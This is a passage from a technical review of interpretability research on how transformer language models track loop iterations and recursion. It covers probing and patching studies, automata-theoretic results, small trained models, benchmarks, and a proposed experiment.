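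The subtraction is necessary because the question alone biases the model toward the digit 1. A program counts as ready at the first layer where this test and the probe both give the right answer. Readiness is close to what this report calls usable, but stricter, because the later layers have to produce the answer without the code.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap between the first correct probe and readiness averaged 10.7 layers, about 38 percent of the network's depth. In the other models, it ranged from 24 to 42 percent. The 10.7-layer average covers all six families, not just loops, and includes only programs that passed both tests. For the two loop families, the average gaps across all 16 models, as percentages of depth, are as follows:

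| Landmark | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe first correct | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Both tests first correct | 42.0 | 43.4 |
| Gap, for programs with both landmarks | 32.9 | 31.2 |

The readiness test doesn't seem to depend much on the artificial second prompt. When the group instead kept the original prompt and blocked attention from the question to the code after a given layer, accuracy rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.978).

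The early availability is harder to interpret. Twelve percent of the way through 28 layers is layer 3 or 4, which leaves little room for up to four updates. Availability is measured by the first layer at which the probe is right, and the probe can be right by chance. If it guessed independently among ten digits at each of four layers, it would be right at least once 34 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, requiring correct answers at three layers in a row, and the gap remained around 10 layers.

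That rule removes lucky single guesses but not shortcuts that work at every layer. Some digits are more common answers than others, and in the two-variable programs the answer is always one of the starting values plus 1 or 2. A probe that can read the starting values and the number of updates could guess many answers from the text alone. The group reports no text-only baseline to show how many. "Available" may therefore sometimes mean that the probe can guess the answer before the model has computed it.

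Chen and colleagues found better evidence that readiness marks a real change. They copied hidden states into another prompt, about a variable `x`, and let the model output any token in its vocabulary. States from the loop programs produced the right digit 9.9 percent of the time when they came from layers before readiness, 19.8 percent at readiness and 26.6 percent shortly after. The rate doubled at readiness, but most of the states still failed to produce the right digit.

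### Where the two forms part

The probe finds the answer at similar depths in loops and unrolled programs, but the two forms differ later, as these results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show. The probe was right at some layer for 98.4 percent of the programs in each form, and the results are percentages of those programs.

| Outcome | Passed both tests at one layer? | What happened at the end | Loop | Unrolled |
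|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | Right answer | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Overprocessed | Yes | Wrong answer | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| Misresolved | No | Late layers settled on a wrong digit | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Unresolved | No | Late layers settled on no digit | 23.8 | 34.9 |

More of the loops became ready than of the unrolled programs, 66.6 percent against 54.7 percent (the sum of the first two rows). Of the programs that became ready, 53 percent of the loops and 51 percent of the unrolled programs ended with the right answer. Nearly all of the loop form's advantage therefore arises between availability and readiness.

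Readiness isn't required for a right answer, however. In each form, the model still produced the correct digit for 270 programs that never became ready. It may have answered these by going back to the code in its late layers, which the readiness test prevents.

#### Two late feed-forward layers

To find the parts of the network responsible, Chen and colleagues took 107 pairs of two-variable programs and compared the correct digit's logit in the two forms at each layer, numbered 0 to 27. The logits stayed close up to layer 21. After that, the logit grew increasingly higher in the loop version, with the gap peaking at 2.76 at layer 26. Over layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward layers (MLPs) added 1.34 to the loop's advantage, almost exactly the amount contributed by layer 26 alone, while attention reduced it by 0.97.

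The group then copied the outputs of single components from the model's run on a loop into its run on the unrolled version. The table gives the results for pairs in which the model had originally answered the unrolled version incorrectly.

| Output copied | Rise in correct digit's logit | Share of gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layers 25 and 26, from loop twin | 0.87 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
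| MLP, layer 26, from loop twin | 0.47 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| MLP, layer 26, from unrelated program | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |
| Attention, layer 26, from loop twin | 0.17 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |

Only 13 of the 70 wrong answers changed to the right one, even though 82.6 percent of the gap closed. Part of the reason is that the percentage is based only on the correct digit's logit, which can rise almost to its level in the loop run while a wrong digit's logit remains higher. Some of the loop twins may also have been wrong, in which case closing the gap completely would not produce a right answer.

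At layer 26, an unrelated donor program closed about half as much of the gap as the matched one, so only about half of the matched donor's effect depends on the pairing. The experiment didn't test an unrelated donor on layers 25 and 26 together, so we don't know how much of the 82.6 percent such a donor would have closed.

The matched donor also has the same answer as the program it goes into, so the two layers may contribute only the answer, 6, and nothing about a loop. A donor that reaches 6 by plain arithmetic would help distinguish these possibilities. If it worked as well as the loop twin, the late layers would be writing digits regardless of the program's form.

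The experiment localises the computation to layers, not to individual neurons, because it copied the output of all 18,944 neurons in a feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B together. It covers just one model and the two-variable programs, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to that setting.

The same caution applies to a related effect. In programs that become ready but end with a wrong answer, a competing digit overtakes the right one late in the network. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 65 of 82 such crossovers occurred in layers 22 to 27. The group attributed each crossover to either attention or the feed-forward layers. Attention accounted for 67 percent of them in the Qwen2.5 base models, 51 percent in the Qwen2.5-Coder models, 25 percent in DeepSeek-Coder and 12.5 percent in the Llama family. The late change occurs in several model families, but the component mainly responsible differs among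 them.

#### Bringing an earlier state back

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by mixing an earlier hidden state into a later layer, in a ratio of 30 to 70. For loops that had become ready and then gone wrong, they mixed the ready state back in two layers later, which corrected 45.8 percent of the answers. However, the same treatment made the model answer wrongly on about a third of 25 loop programs that it had originally answered correctly.

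For loops that never became ready, they took the first state on which the probe was right and inserted it four layers before the end. This corrected 30 percent of the answers, and 84 percent of the programs that the model had originally answered correctly stayed correct. In the corrected cases, the model probably had the answer in some form but failed to develop it. As with the late MLPs, inserting states from other programs with the same answer would have been a useful control.

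### Nested function calls

The sharpest decline in the study came from nesting function calls, with resolved cases falling from 61.1 percent at call depth one to 2.5 percent at depth three. At depth one, the program calls a function that computes the answer. At depth three, the first function calls a second, which calls a third. None of these programs use recursion.

The table compares this with arithmetic programs of two and four steps. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of ready programs that ended with the right answer.

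| Programs | Became ready | Resolved | Stayed correct once ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, two steps | 68.0% | 42.6% | 63% |
| Arithmetic, four steps | 60.1% | 12.6% | 21% |
| Calls, depth one | about 79% | 61.1% | 77% |
| Calls, depth three | about 40% | 2.5% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that arithmetic fails mainly after readiness, whereas function calls fail mainly before it. The numbers support the claim about arithmetic better than the one about function calls. From depth one to depth three, the share of programs that became ready halved, but the share of ready programs that stayed correct fell to about a twelfth of what it was. If the ready programs at depth three had stayed correct as often as those at depth one, about 31 percent would have been resolved instead of 2.5 percent.

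Some of this may be an artefact of counting a program as ready after a single correct layer. With 28 layers, a model that never works out a nested call still has many chances to pass both tests once by accident. Breaking down the stricter rule's results by call depth would help to settle this, but the group reports them only for all programs together.

### Going through the iterations or skipping them

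The probe in this study reads the final answer. It doesn't look for the loop counter or the intermediate values of `u` and `v`, so a high score is compatible with a model that works through the iterations and with one that jumps to the end. In the two-variable loop, a jump is easy. If $f$ stands for one update, then

$$f(u,v) = (v,\ u+1), \qquad f^2(u,v) = (u+1,\ v+1), \qquad f^4(u,v) = (u+2,\ v+2)$$

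A model that has learned this pattern needs only the starting values and the number of iterations. The loop version gives that number as a digit, while the unrolled version requires the model to count identical lines. This could explain some of the loop form's advantage even if the model has no representation of repetition.

Combining updates before applying them is also a general method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied it in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* with a simpler task. The model is given a series of rearrangements of a few objects and has to give their final order. A transformer could apply one rearrangement per layer, covering about $\ell$ of them by layer $\ell$. Or each layer could combine neighbouring groups of rearrangements, doubling the number covered each time and reaching $2^\ell$ by layer $\ell$. Sixteen rearrangements would need about 16 layers by the first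 method and 4 by the second.

The share of positions at which a probe can read the current order should grow linearly with depth if a model simulates one step per layer, and double with each layer if it groups steps. Patching should show a matching pattern in how far the relevant information has moved towards the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues consistently found the grouping pattern, both in pretrained models and in models trained from scratch, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used grouping to find the right one among the rest.

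It is unclear how far this applies to code. Grouping needs a separate token for each update, which a program has only if its loop is unrolled. If Qwen2.5-Coder relied on grouping, the unrolled form should be easier for it, but Chen and colleagues found that the loops were easier. Their loops may have been short enough for other shortcuts to work better.

Another small transformer does seem to take steps in order. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer model on 17-line programs made up of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. To find the value of `z`, the model has to follow the chain back to 8 and ignore other chains. It learned to do this with over 99.9 percent accuracy for chains of up to four assignments.

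They traced the number's route by patching in states from a program whose chain started with a different number. When the answer wasn't in the first two lines, the number moved along the right-hand sides of the assignments. Heads in layers 6 and 7 carried it over the first link, heads in layers 7 to 9 over the next two, and heads in layer 11 to the output. One head in layer 8 helped carry it over both the second and third links. An unrolled loop is a similar chain with arithmetic added, so a larger model might handle it the same way.

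The trained model also kept a shortcut from earlier in training, when it guessed the number in the first or second line. That guess was right 56 percent of the time because long chains tended to start there. The later mechanism built on this shortcut, and in many programs with the answer in line 1, the model still moved the number straight to the end of the prompt at layer 1. A single model can therefore follow a chain in some programs and skip it in others, and an average over all programs would hide the difference.

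Pretrained language models also have identifiable mechanisms for this kind of tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds four groups of attention heads that perform much of the computation when a model predicts which object is in which box. One group, in the later layers, attends to the object and raises its logit. Like the other two studies, this one doesn't involve loops.

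#### What a variable is for

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) includes loop variables, but studies their roles rather than their values. A loop counter is a "stepper", which moves through a predictable series, and a running total is a "gatherer", which accumulates values. The researchers labelled eleven such roles in nearly 127,000 source files and trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion weights to distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it.

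| Input to the probe | AUROC, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.906–0.913 |
| 64 sparse-autoencoder features | 0.853–0.878 |
| Best single feature | 0.722–0.782 |

A single feature carries part of the information, and 64 carry most of it. The information therefore seems to be spread over many features, although one role may still have a compact encoding, since the figures are averages over all eleven. The probe recognised steppers much better in Python (0.972) than in JavaScript (0.682), so its performance may depend on how loops are written in each language.

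Vasson and colleagues also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent for a classifier that used only the text. But at their usual thresholds, the probes still assigned the old role to more than two thirds of the edited variables. Steering the models towards a role often changed the code they wrote, but when the group counted only programs that passed their tests, steering towards a role had no clear advantage over steering in random directions. A variable's role stays the same throughout a loop, so these probes don't show which iteration a program has reached.

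### Transformers that repeat their own layers

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so it would have to learn the same update several times to apply it at several depths. Looped transformers avoid this by running one block of layers repeatedly. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) tested whether each repetition carries out one step of an algorithm. The model was given a list, in random order, of the arrows connecting 16 numbered nodes in a ring, and had to name the node reached after a certain number of hops. This task isn't code, but every intermediate node is known, so a probe can be used to test whether the model represents it.

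A four-layer block applied eight times solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model, which has the same depth but eight times as many weights, never solved it with the same settings, though it did in four of five runs at a lower learning rate.

Probes showed that the two kinds of model solved the problem differently. In most runs, the looped models advanced about one hop per repetition when they had enough repetitions. With only four repetitions for eight hops, they made several hops in each. In the group's example of an ordinary model solving a four-hop problem, probes could decode none of the later nodes in the first 25 layers. All of them, including the answer, became decodable between layers 26 and 30.

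Sesodia and colleagues also copied the state near the answer from a run with a different starting node. The looped model then always gave the other run's answer, provided that the copy came after the second repetition in two training runs and after the sixth in a third. The model clearly uses this state, but it is less certain that it continues hopping from the position the state represents. Both prompts had the same ring, so the copied state may already have contained information about where the walk would end. Copying a state from a different ring is a better test, because the model would have to complete the walk with the new arrows. It did so in only one of five training runs.

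These models have at most 26 million weights, and larger looped language models don't show the same regular progress. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that their hidden states often settle into a fixed cycle, in which each repetition goes through stages like those of an ordinary transformer. In eight models examined in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), most tokens were decided in the first or second repetition, and harder problems did not change the pattern.

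## Recursion

Recursion is usually harder for a model than a loop, because the model must keep track of the unfinished calls and resume them in reverse order. In theory, a transformer can imitate this process up to a limited depth, and small trained models do learn shortcuts that work on most inputs. But no published study appears to have located a mechanism for recursion inside a pretrained code model.

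### What each call leaves unfinished

For `factorial(3)`, the unfinished work is a list of multiplications.

| Step | Multiplications still waiting, newest last |
|---|---|
| `factorial(3)` calls `factorial(2)` | 3 × ? |
| `factorial(2)` calls `factorial(1)` | 3 × ?, 2 × ? |
| `factorial(1)` calls `factorial(0)` | 3 × ?, 2 × ?, 1 × ? |
| `factorial(0)` returns 1 | 3 × ?, 2 × ?, 1 × ? |
| `factorial(1)` returns 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × ?, 2 × ? |
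| `factorial(2)` returns 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × ? |
| `factorial(3)` returns 3 × 2 = 6 | none |

This is a mild case because the waiting numbers are consecutive and multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a model could get the right answer by treating the function as a loop.

Tree traversal is harder to fake. In a binary tree, each node has a value and up to two subtrees. An in-order traversal lists the left subtree, then the node's own value, then the right subtree:

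```
def inorder(node):
    if node is None:
        return []
    return inorder(node.left) + [node.value] + inorder(node.right)
```

Take a tree with `a` at the root, `c` on its left and `t` on its right. The traversal gives `c`, `a`, `t`.

| Step | Work still waiting | Values listed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start at `a`, go left | value and right subtree of `a` | none |
| Reach `c`, find nothing on its left | value and right subtree of `a`; value and right side of `c` | none |
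| List `c`, find nothing on its right | value and right subtree of `a` | `c` |
| List `a`, go right | only the return from `a` | `c`, `a` |
| List `t`, find nothing below it | only the return from `a` | `c`, `a`, `t` |

A pre-order traversal lists each node's value before its subtrees. If the input writes a tree as `a(c, t)`, a model can produce the pre-order list `a`, `c`, `t` by copying the letters from left to right and skipping the punctuation. This doesn't work for an in-order traversal. In a long chain of left children, for example, the model has to output the values in reverse, so it can't list any until it has read them all.

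### What one forward pass can do

A transformer with 28 layers performs 28 rounds of computation for each token it produces, however deep the recursion goes. If each layer handled one call or one return, the model could follow 14 nested calls down and back up.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can often do much better than one step per layer. Their results concern finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states $Q$. Each input $\sigma_t$ moves the machine from one state to the next by a fixed rule:

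$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

The basic method is to work out what each input would do to every possible state and then combine these effects in groups. Li, Guo and Andreas found the same kind of grouping in models that tracked rearranged objects. A thousand inputs need about ten rounds of grouping.

The table gives the four main theorems for a sequence of $T$ inputs.

| Theorem | Applies to | Layers needed | Conditions |
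|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every finite automaton | grows with log $T$ | width grows with the square of the number of states |
| 2 | "solvable" automata | independent of $T$ | width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states, and also grows with $T$ |
| 3 | a position on a line of $n$ places, with steps left and right | 2 | width grows with $n$ and $T$ |
| 4 | automata that are not solvable | cannot be independent of $T$ | width at most polynomial in $T$, numerical precision of order log $T$, and an unproved conjecture about circuits |

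An automaton is solvable if one can build it from simple memory units and counters that wrap around, like a clock. An automaton that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects is not solvable. The conjecture in Theorem 4 is that two classes of parallel circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.

None of these theorems covers recursion of unlimited depth, because the number of possible stacks (lists of pending calls) is then infinite. A limit on depth makes it finite. If each pending call holds one digit and at most three calls can be pending, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 possible stacks. With a limit of six, there are 1,111,111. The construction in Theorem 1 would need a width that grows with the square of this number, so the construction soon becomes impractical, though a more efficient one might need far less width.

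Tracking only the call depth takes much less computation. If a call is a step to the right and a return is a step to the left, the position on the line in Theorem 3 is the number of pending calls, and two layers are enough to track it. A model could therefore represent that three calls are pending without representing what any of them holds.

The theorems also assume that the input lists every step. Source code contains a recursive call only once, so a model would first have to work out the sequence of calls and returns. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will produce them. Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers did learn shortcuts for a wide range of automata through ordinary training, but these shortcuts worked poorly on unfamiliar inputs, including longer sequences.

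### Writing the steps down

A model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and the text can store unfinished work. For `factorial(3)`, the model could write `3 * factorial(2)`, then `3 * (2 * factorial(1))`, and so on. It needs to find and rewrite only one small part of the expression at a time. Liu and colleagues similarly found that training on written intermediate steps, with an emphasis on recent ones, guided transformers towards step-by-step solutions and away from brittle shortcuts.

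*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026; "CFG" here means context-free grammar) cites a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can recognise context-free languages, which allow arbitrarily deep nesting, if the number of steps they write out can grow polynomially with the length of the input. This proof, too, only establishes what some set of weights could do.

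Large models sometimes write out a stack. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) describes a bracket-matching test in which models could spend many hidden reasoning tokens checking the input's length and updating a stack, even though the prompt asked for only the answer. This limited how long the test sequences could be.

Another approach moves the stack outside the network. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can write special tokens for "call" and "return". *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this design as a stack of frames. A call opens a new frame for a smaller problem, the model sees only that frame, and a return passes the answer back to the frame below. Because the surrounding software stores the pending calls, solving a deeply recursive problem this way is not evidence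 of a stack in the model's weights or hidden states.

### Small models trained on recursive functions

The most detailed studies of how transformers work internally on a recursive task are *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) and its follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). Both study structural recursion, in which a function calls itself only on smaller parts of its input and therefore always stops. The main experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on a function's inputs and outputs. The models never saw the function's code, so the results concern learning a recursive computation rather than reading a recursive program.

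#### Adding one to a binary number

The first task was to add 1 to a binary number. If the last digit is 0, the function changes it to 1. If the last digit is 1, the function changes it to 0 and calls itself on the digits before it. Writing $s$ for the function, 11 becomes 12 like this:

$$s(1011) = s(101)\,0 = s(10)\,00 = 1100$$

The depth of the recursion is the number of 1s at the end of the input. The model had two encoder layers and two decoder layers, each with two attention heads, and trained on up to 131,072 numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on numbers in the usual order and on numbers with the digits reversed.

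The researchers formed their first hypothesis from attention maps. In the last decoder layer, one head attended to the digit where the recursive part began, and they called it a "recursion head". It appeared only when the learning rate was high enough. They then tested the hypothesis by changing digits and position signals while the model was generating its answer.

In the usual order, the model could recover from a wrong digit in its partial answer. But when the researchers moved the position signal that marked the start of the recursive part to a random place, the model began writing a 1 followed by 0s from there. They concluded that it had learned this procedure:

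1. Find the run of 1s at the end of the input, and the input's total length.
2. Copy the digits up to the last 0, but not the 0 itself.
3. Write a 1, then 0s until the answer reaches the right length.

On 1011, this means copying the first 1, writing another 1 and adding two 0s. The answer is correct, but the procedure never calls itself or keeps a stack.

The reconstruction also predicts which inputs the model should fail on. The number 111 has no 0 to change, and the answer, 1000, is one digit longer than the input. The model always failed on such numbers. Of all the errors that the model with the higher learning rate made, 91 percent were answers with one 0 too few, such as 100 instead of 1000. The paper's claim that it correctly predicted 91 percent of failures refers to this share.

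These numbers have the deepest recursion for their length, but only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 consist entirely of 1s. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues repeated such examples in the training data, which greatly improved the results on them and hardly affected other numbers. The original failure therefore came partly from the training data and doesn't show a fixed limit of the architecture.

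When the digits were in reverse order, the model learned a different procedure. It wrote 0s until it reached the first 0 in the input, wrote a 1 there, and copied the rest. The 1 in its output seemed to be the signal to start copying. To check this, Zhang and colleagues changed a 0 in the partial answer to a 1, before the point where the 1 belonged. The model then copied all the remaining digits in about 93 percent of cases.

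#### Probes for recursion depth

The 2023 study also used linear probes to look for signs of recursion in the hidden states. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new examples.

| Property | Hidden states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number needs recursion | encoder, averaged over digits | 51–66% |
| How deep the recursion goes | encoder, averaged over digits | 13–14% |
| Depth at each digit, usual order | decoder | 53–54% |
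| Depth at each digit, reverse order | decoder | 32–37% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models showed no explicit sign of a recursive algorithm or of tracking depth. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. The models solved most of the task, so they must have had some information about whether a number ended in 1. Plots of the encoder's hidden states also separated the digits in the recursive part from the others. Averaging over all the digits may have hidden a difference at individual digits. The models' failure on numbers such as 111 is stronger evidence against a recursive algorithm, which would treat them like any other number.

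#### Traversing a tree

The second task in the 2024 paper was tree traversal. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer models on 20,000 random trees with five or six levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The models learned pre-order traversal but failed completely at in-order traversal. In the pre-order task, the attention heads attended mostly to the node values and ignored the brackets, as expected of a model that copies from left to right.

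The researchers also trained models to carry out only one, two or three steps of a traversal. Using activation patching on one attention head at a time, they found that the most important heads were usually those through which the decoder reads the input, including some that tracked opening and closing brackets. The procedures depended on the number of steps. For two steps, a model could copy the root from the start of a bracketed sequence, but for three it also used brackets in its own earlier output to find the right parent node.

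Models with more layers or heads could handle more complex trees. This fits the idea of a separate trick for each depth, although larger models might also do better for other reasons. Patching one head at a time can't reveal the whole mechanism, and the researchers did not claim it had.

In the 2024 study, even a one-layer model easily learned a single step of the binary task, with more than 99 percent accuracy on numbers up to 20 digits longer than those in training. In principle, a stack of $D$ such layers could handle recursion of depth $D$, if the model could also detect when to stop. The hard part in these experiments was combining the steps, which the models often avoided.

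### Large models on recursive tasks

The same study tested GPT-4 with ten examples in the prompt for the binary task, and with stepwise instructions for tree traversal. The table gives the share of correct answers on the first attempt.

| Task | Answer only | All steps written out |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1, usual order | 20% | 30% |
| Add 1, reverse order | 20% | 45% |
| Pre-order traversal, depth 5 | 100% | 80% |
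| In-order traversal, depth 5 | 50% | 10% |

Writing out the steps helped on the binary task but hurt on the tree task. It makes a deep computation possible only if nearly every step is correct. At 90 percent accuracy per step, ten steps would all be correct only 35 percent of the time. On the binary task, the most common error was failing to stop after changing a 0 to a 1 (71 percent for GPT-4). Pre-order traversal was easier than in-order traversal, as it was for the small models.

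*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) tested models on actual recursive code. Each model received a Python program with numbered lines and had to list the lines in the order they would run. The recursion subset contained 66 programs and 330 traces. The best score on this subset was 3.0 percent, from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with written reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.7 percent, compared with 66.2 percent on simpler programs. Beyond a certain depth, the models lost track of the recursion and often produced endless loops.

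Recursion may not be the main reason for the low scores. The programs and traces were longer, and even on the simpler programs, Gemini was right on only 1 to 2 percent of traces with more than 40 lines. When Beger and Dutta checked five of Gemini's traces by hand for each advanced topic, the most common first errors were about whether to list the lines that define functions, which has little to do with pending calls. A fairer test would compare recursive and iterative programs with traces of equal length.

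The models in CoCoNUT date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores don't describe current systems. Newer benchmarks cover related abilities, but none of them provides an updated score for recursion:

- *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) asks which functions call which in real programs. The best of ten models had an average F1 score of 72.9 percent, but the result doesn't separate recursive calls from others.
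- *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) uses whole software projects. Its typical question involves 603 function calls and up to eight calls pending at once, but a deep stack can arise without any function calling itself.
- *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests eight frontier models on chains of logical rules. Accuracy fell towards chance beyond depth 10. Longer inputs and deeper proofs each made the task harder, even when the researchers separated the two. The programs contain no recursion.

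#### Nested code in an unfamiliar language

Li and colleagues (2026) use "recursion depth" to mean the number of loops and branches nested inside one another. The programs in their study control a robot on a grid, and no function calls itself. The recursion is in the grammar, which allows a statement to contain other statements. The prompt gives the grammar of an invented language, often with meaningless words such as `v_takv` in place of `loop`, and the model has to translate instructions into that language.

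The researchers checked whether the code followed the grammar, whether it had the right effect, and whether its syntax tree was identical to the correct one. These are some of the results for 200 tasks at depth 10, in percent:

| Model | Follows the grammar | Right effect | Identical tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
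| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

Requiring an identical tree is strict. A model that writes 7 instead of `(3 + 4)` fails even if it nests all the loops correctly, and Li and colleagues list such simplifications among the common errors.

One model, Mimo-V2-flash, was tested at different depths. From depth 2 to depth 20, the share of identical trees fell from 39.0 to 0.5 percent, and the share of programs that followed the grammar fell from 42.0 to 10.0 percent. Without written reasoning, only 9.5 percent of programs followed the grammar at depth 2. Deeper programs in this test also tend to be longer, because each new block can contain several statements, so length may explain part of the decline.

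Tracing recursive code correctly does not show where a model encodes recursion. The model could be using a stack in its hidden states, taking a shortcut, or rereading what it has already written. *CoCoNUT*, the grammar study and *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) examine only model output. The last of these found that pictures of shapes could steer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 towards or away from recursive solutions to coding problems.

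### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used probes, ablation or patching to compare recursive and iterative versions of the same function in a pretrained code model. In the nearest work, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had trouble with nested calls, but none of their functions called itself, and Zhong and colleagues built a probing dataset that excludes recursive functions.

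Such an experiment would first have to separate recursion from its surface features. These two programs contain exactly the same tokens:

```
# f is recursive
def f(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + f(n - 1)

def g(n):
    return n

print(g(3))

# f is not recursive
def f(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + g(n - 1)

def g(n):
    return n

print(f(3))
```

Only the names in two calls are swapped, so counting words can't show which `f` is recursive. A probe might still succeed by checking whether the name in the call matches the enclosing function's name. One could test for this with pairs of functions that call each other, which are recursive even though the names don't match.

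A second set of programs would test whether the model represents pending calls as a program runs. This function subtracts the result for the rest of a list from the first item:

```
# recursive
def f(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return items[0] - f(items[1:])

# iterative
def f(items):
    total = 0
    for item in reversed(items):
        total = item - total
    return total
```

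For the list 5, 2, 4, both versions return 5 − (2 − (4 − 0)) = 7. Unlike in `factorial`, the order of the numbers matters, and the waiting numbers can't be worked out from one another. Researchers could ask a model for the answer without written steps, then apply the two tests that Chen and colleagues used for loops, a probe and a check of whether the model's later layers can read the answer. Random names would prevent the model from recognising a familiar function. Because the list is in the prompt, probes for the waiting numbers would need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the text.

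Patching would then test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The second run, on the list 5, 3, 4, gives 6. If a hidden state from the first run carries the pending 2, copying it into the second run should change the answer to 7. Patching in a state from a different list that also gives 7 would show whether the first patch had only carried over the answer. Repeating the test with the iterative version would show whether the same states matter there.

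Finally, the researchers could ablate the heads or neurons that mattered most, and ablate random sets as a control. If performance dropped much more on recursive programs than on iterative ones and ordinary nested calls of similar difficulty, this would be evidence of a component specific to recursion. If it dropped equally on all three, the component would more likely be used for arithmetic or for tracking values in general.
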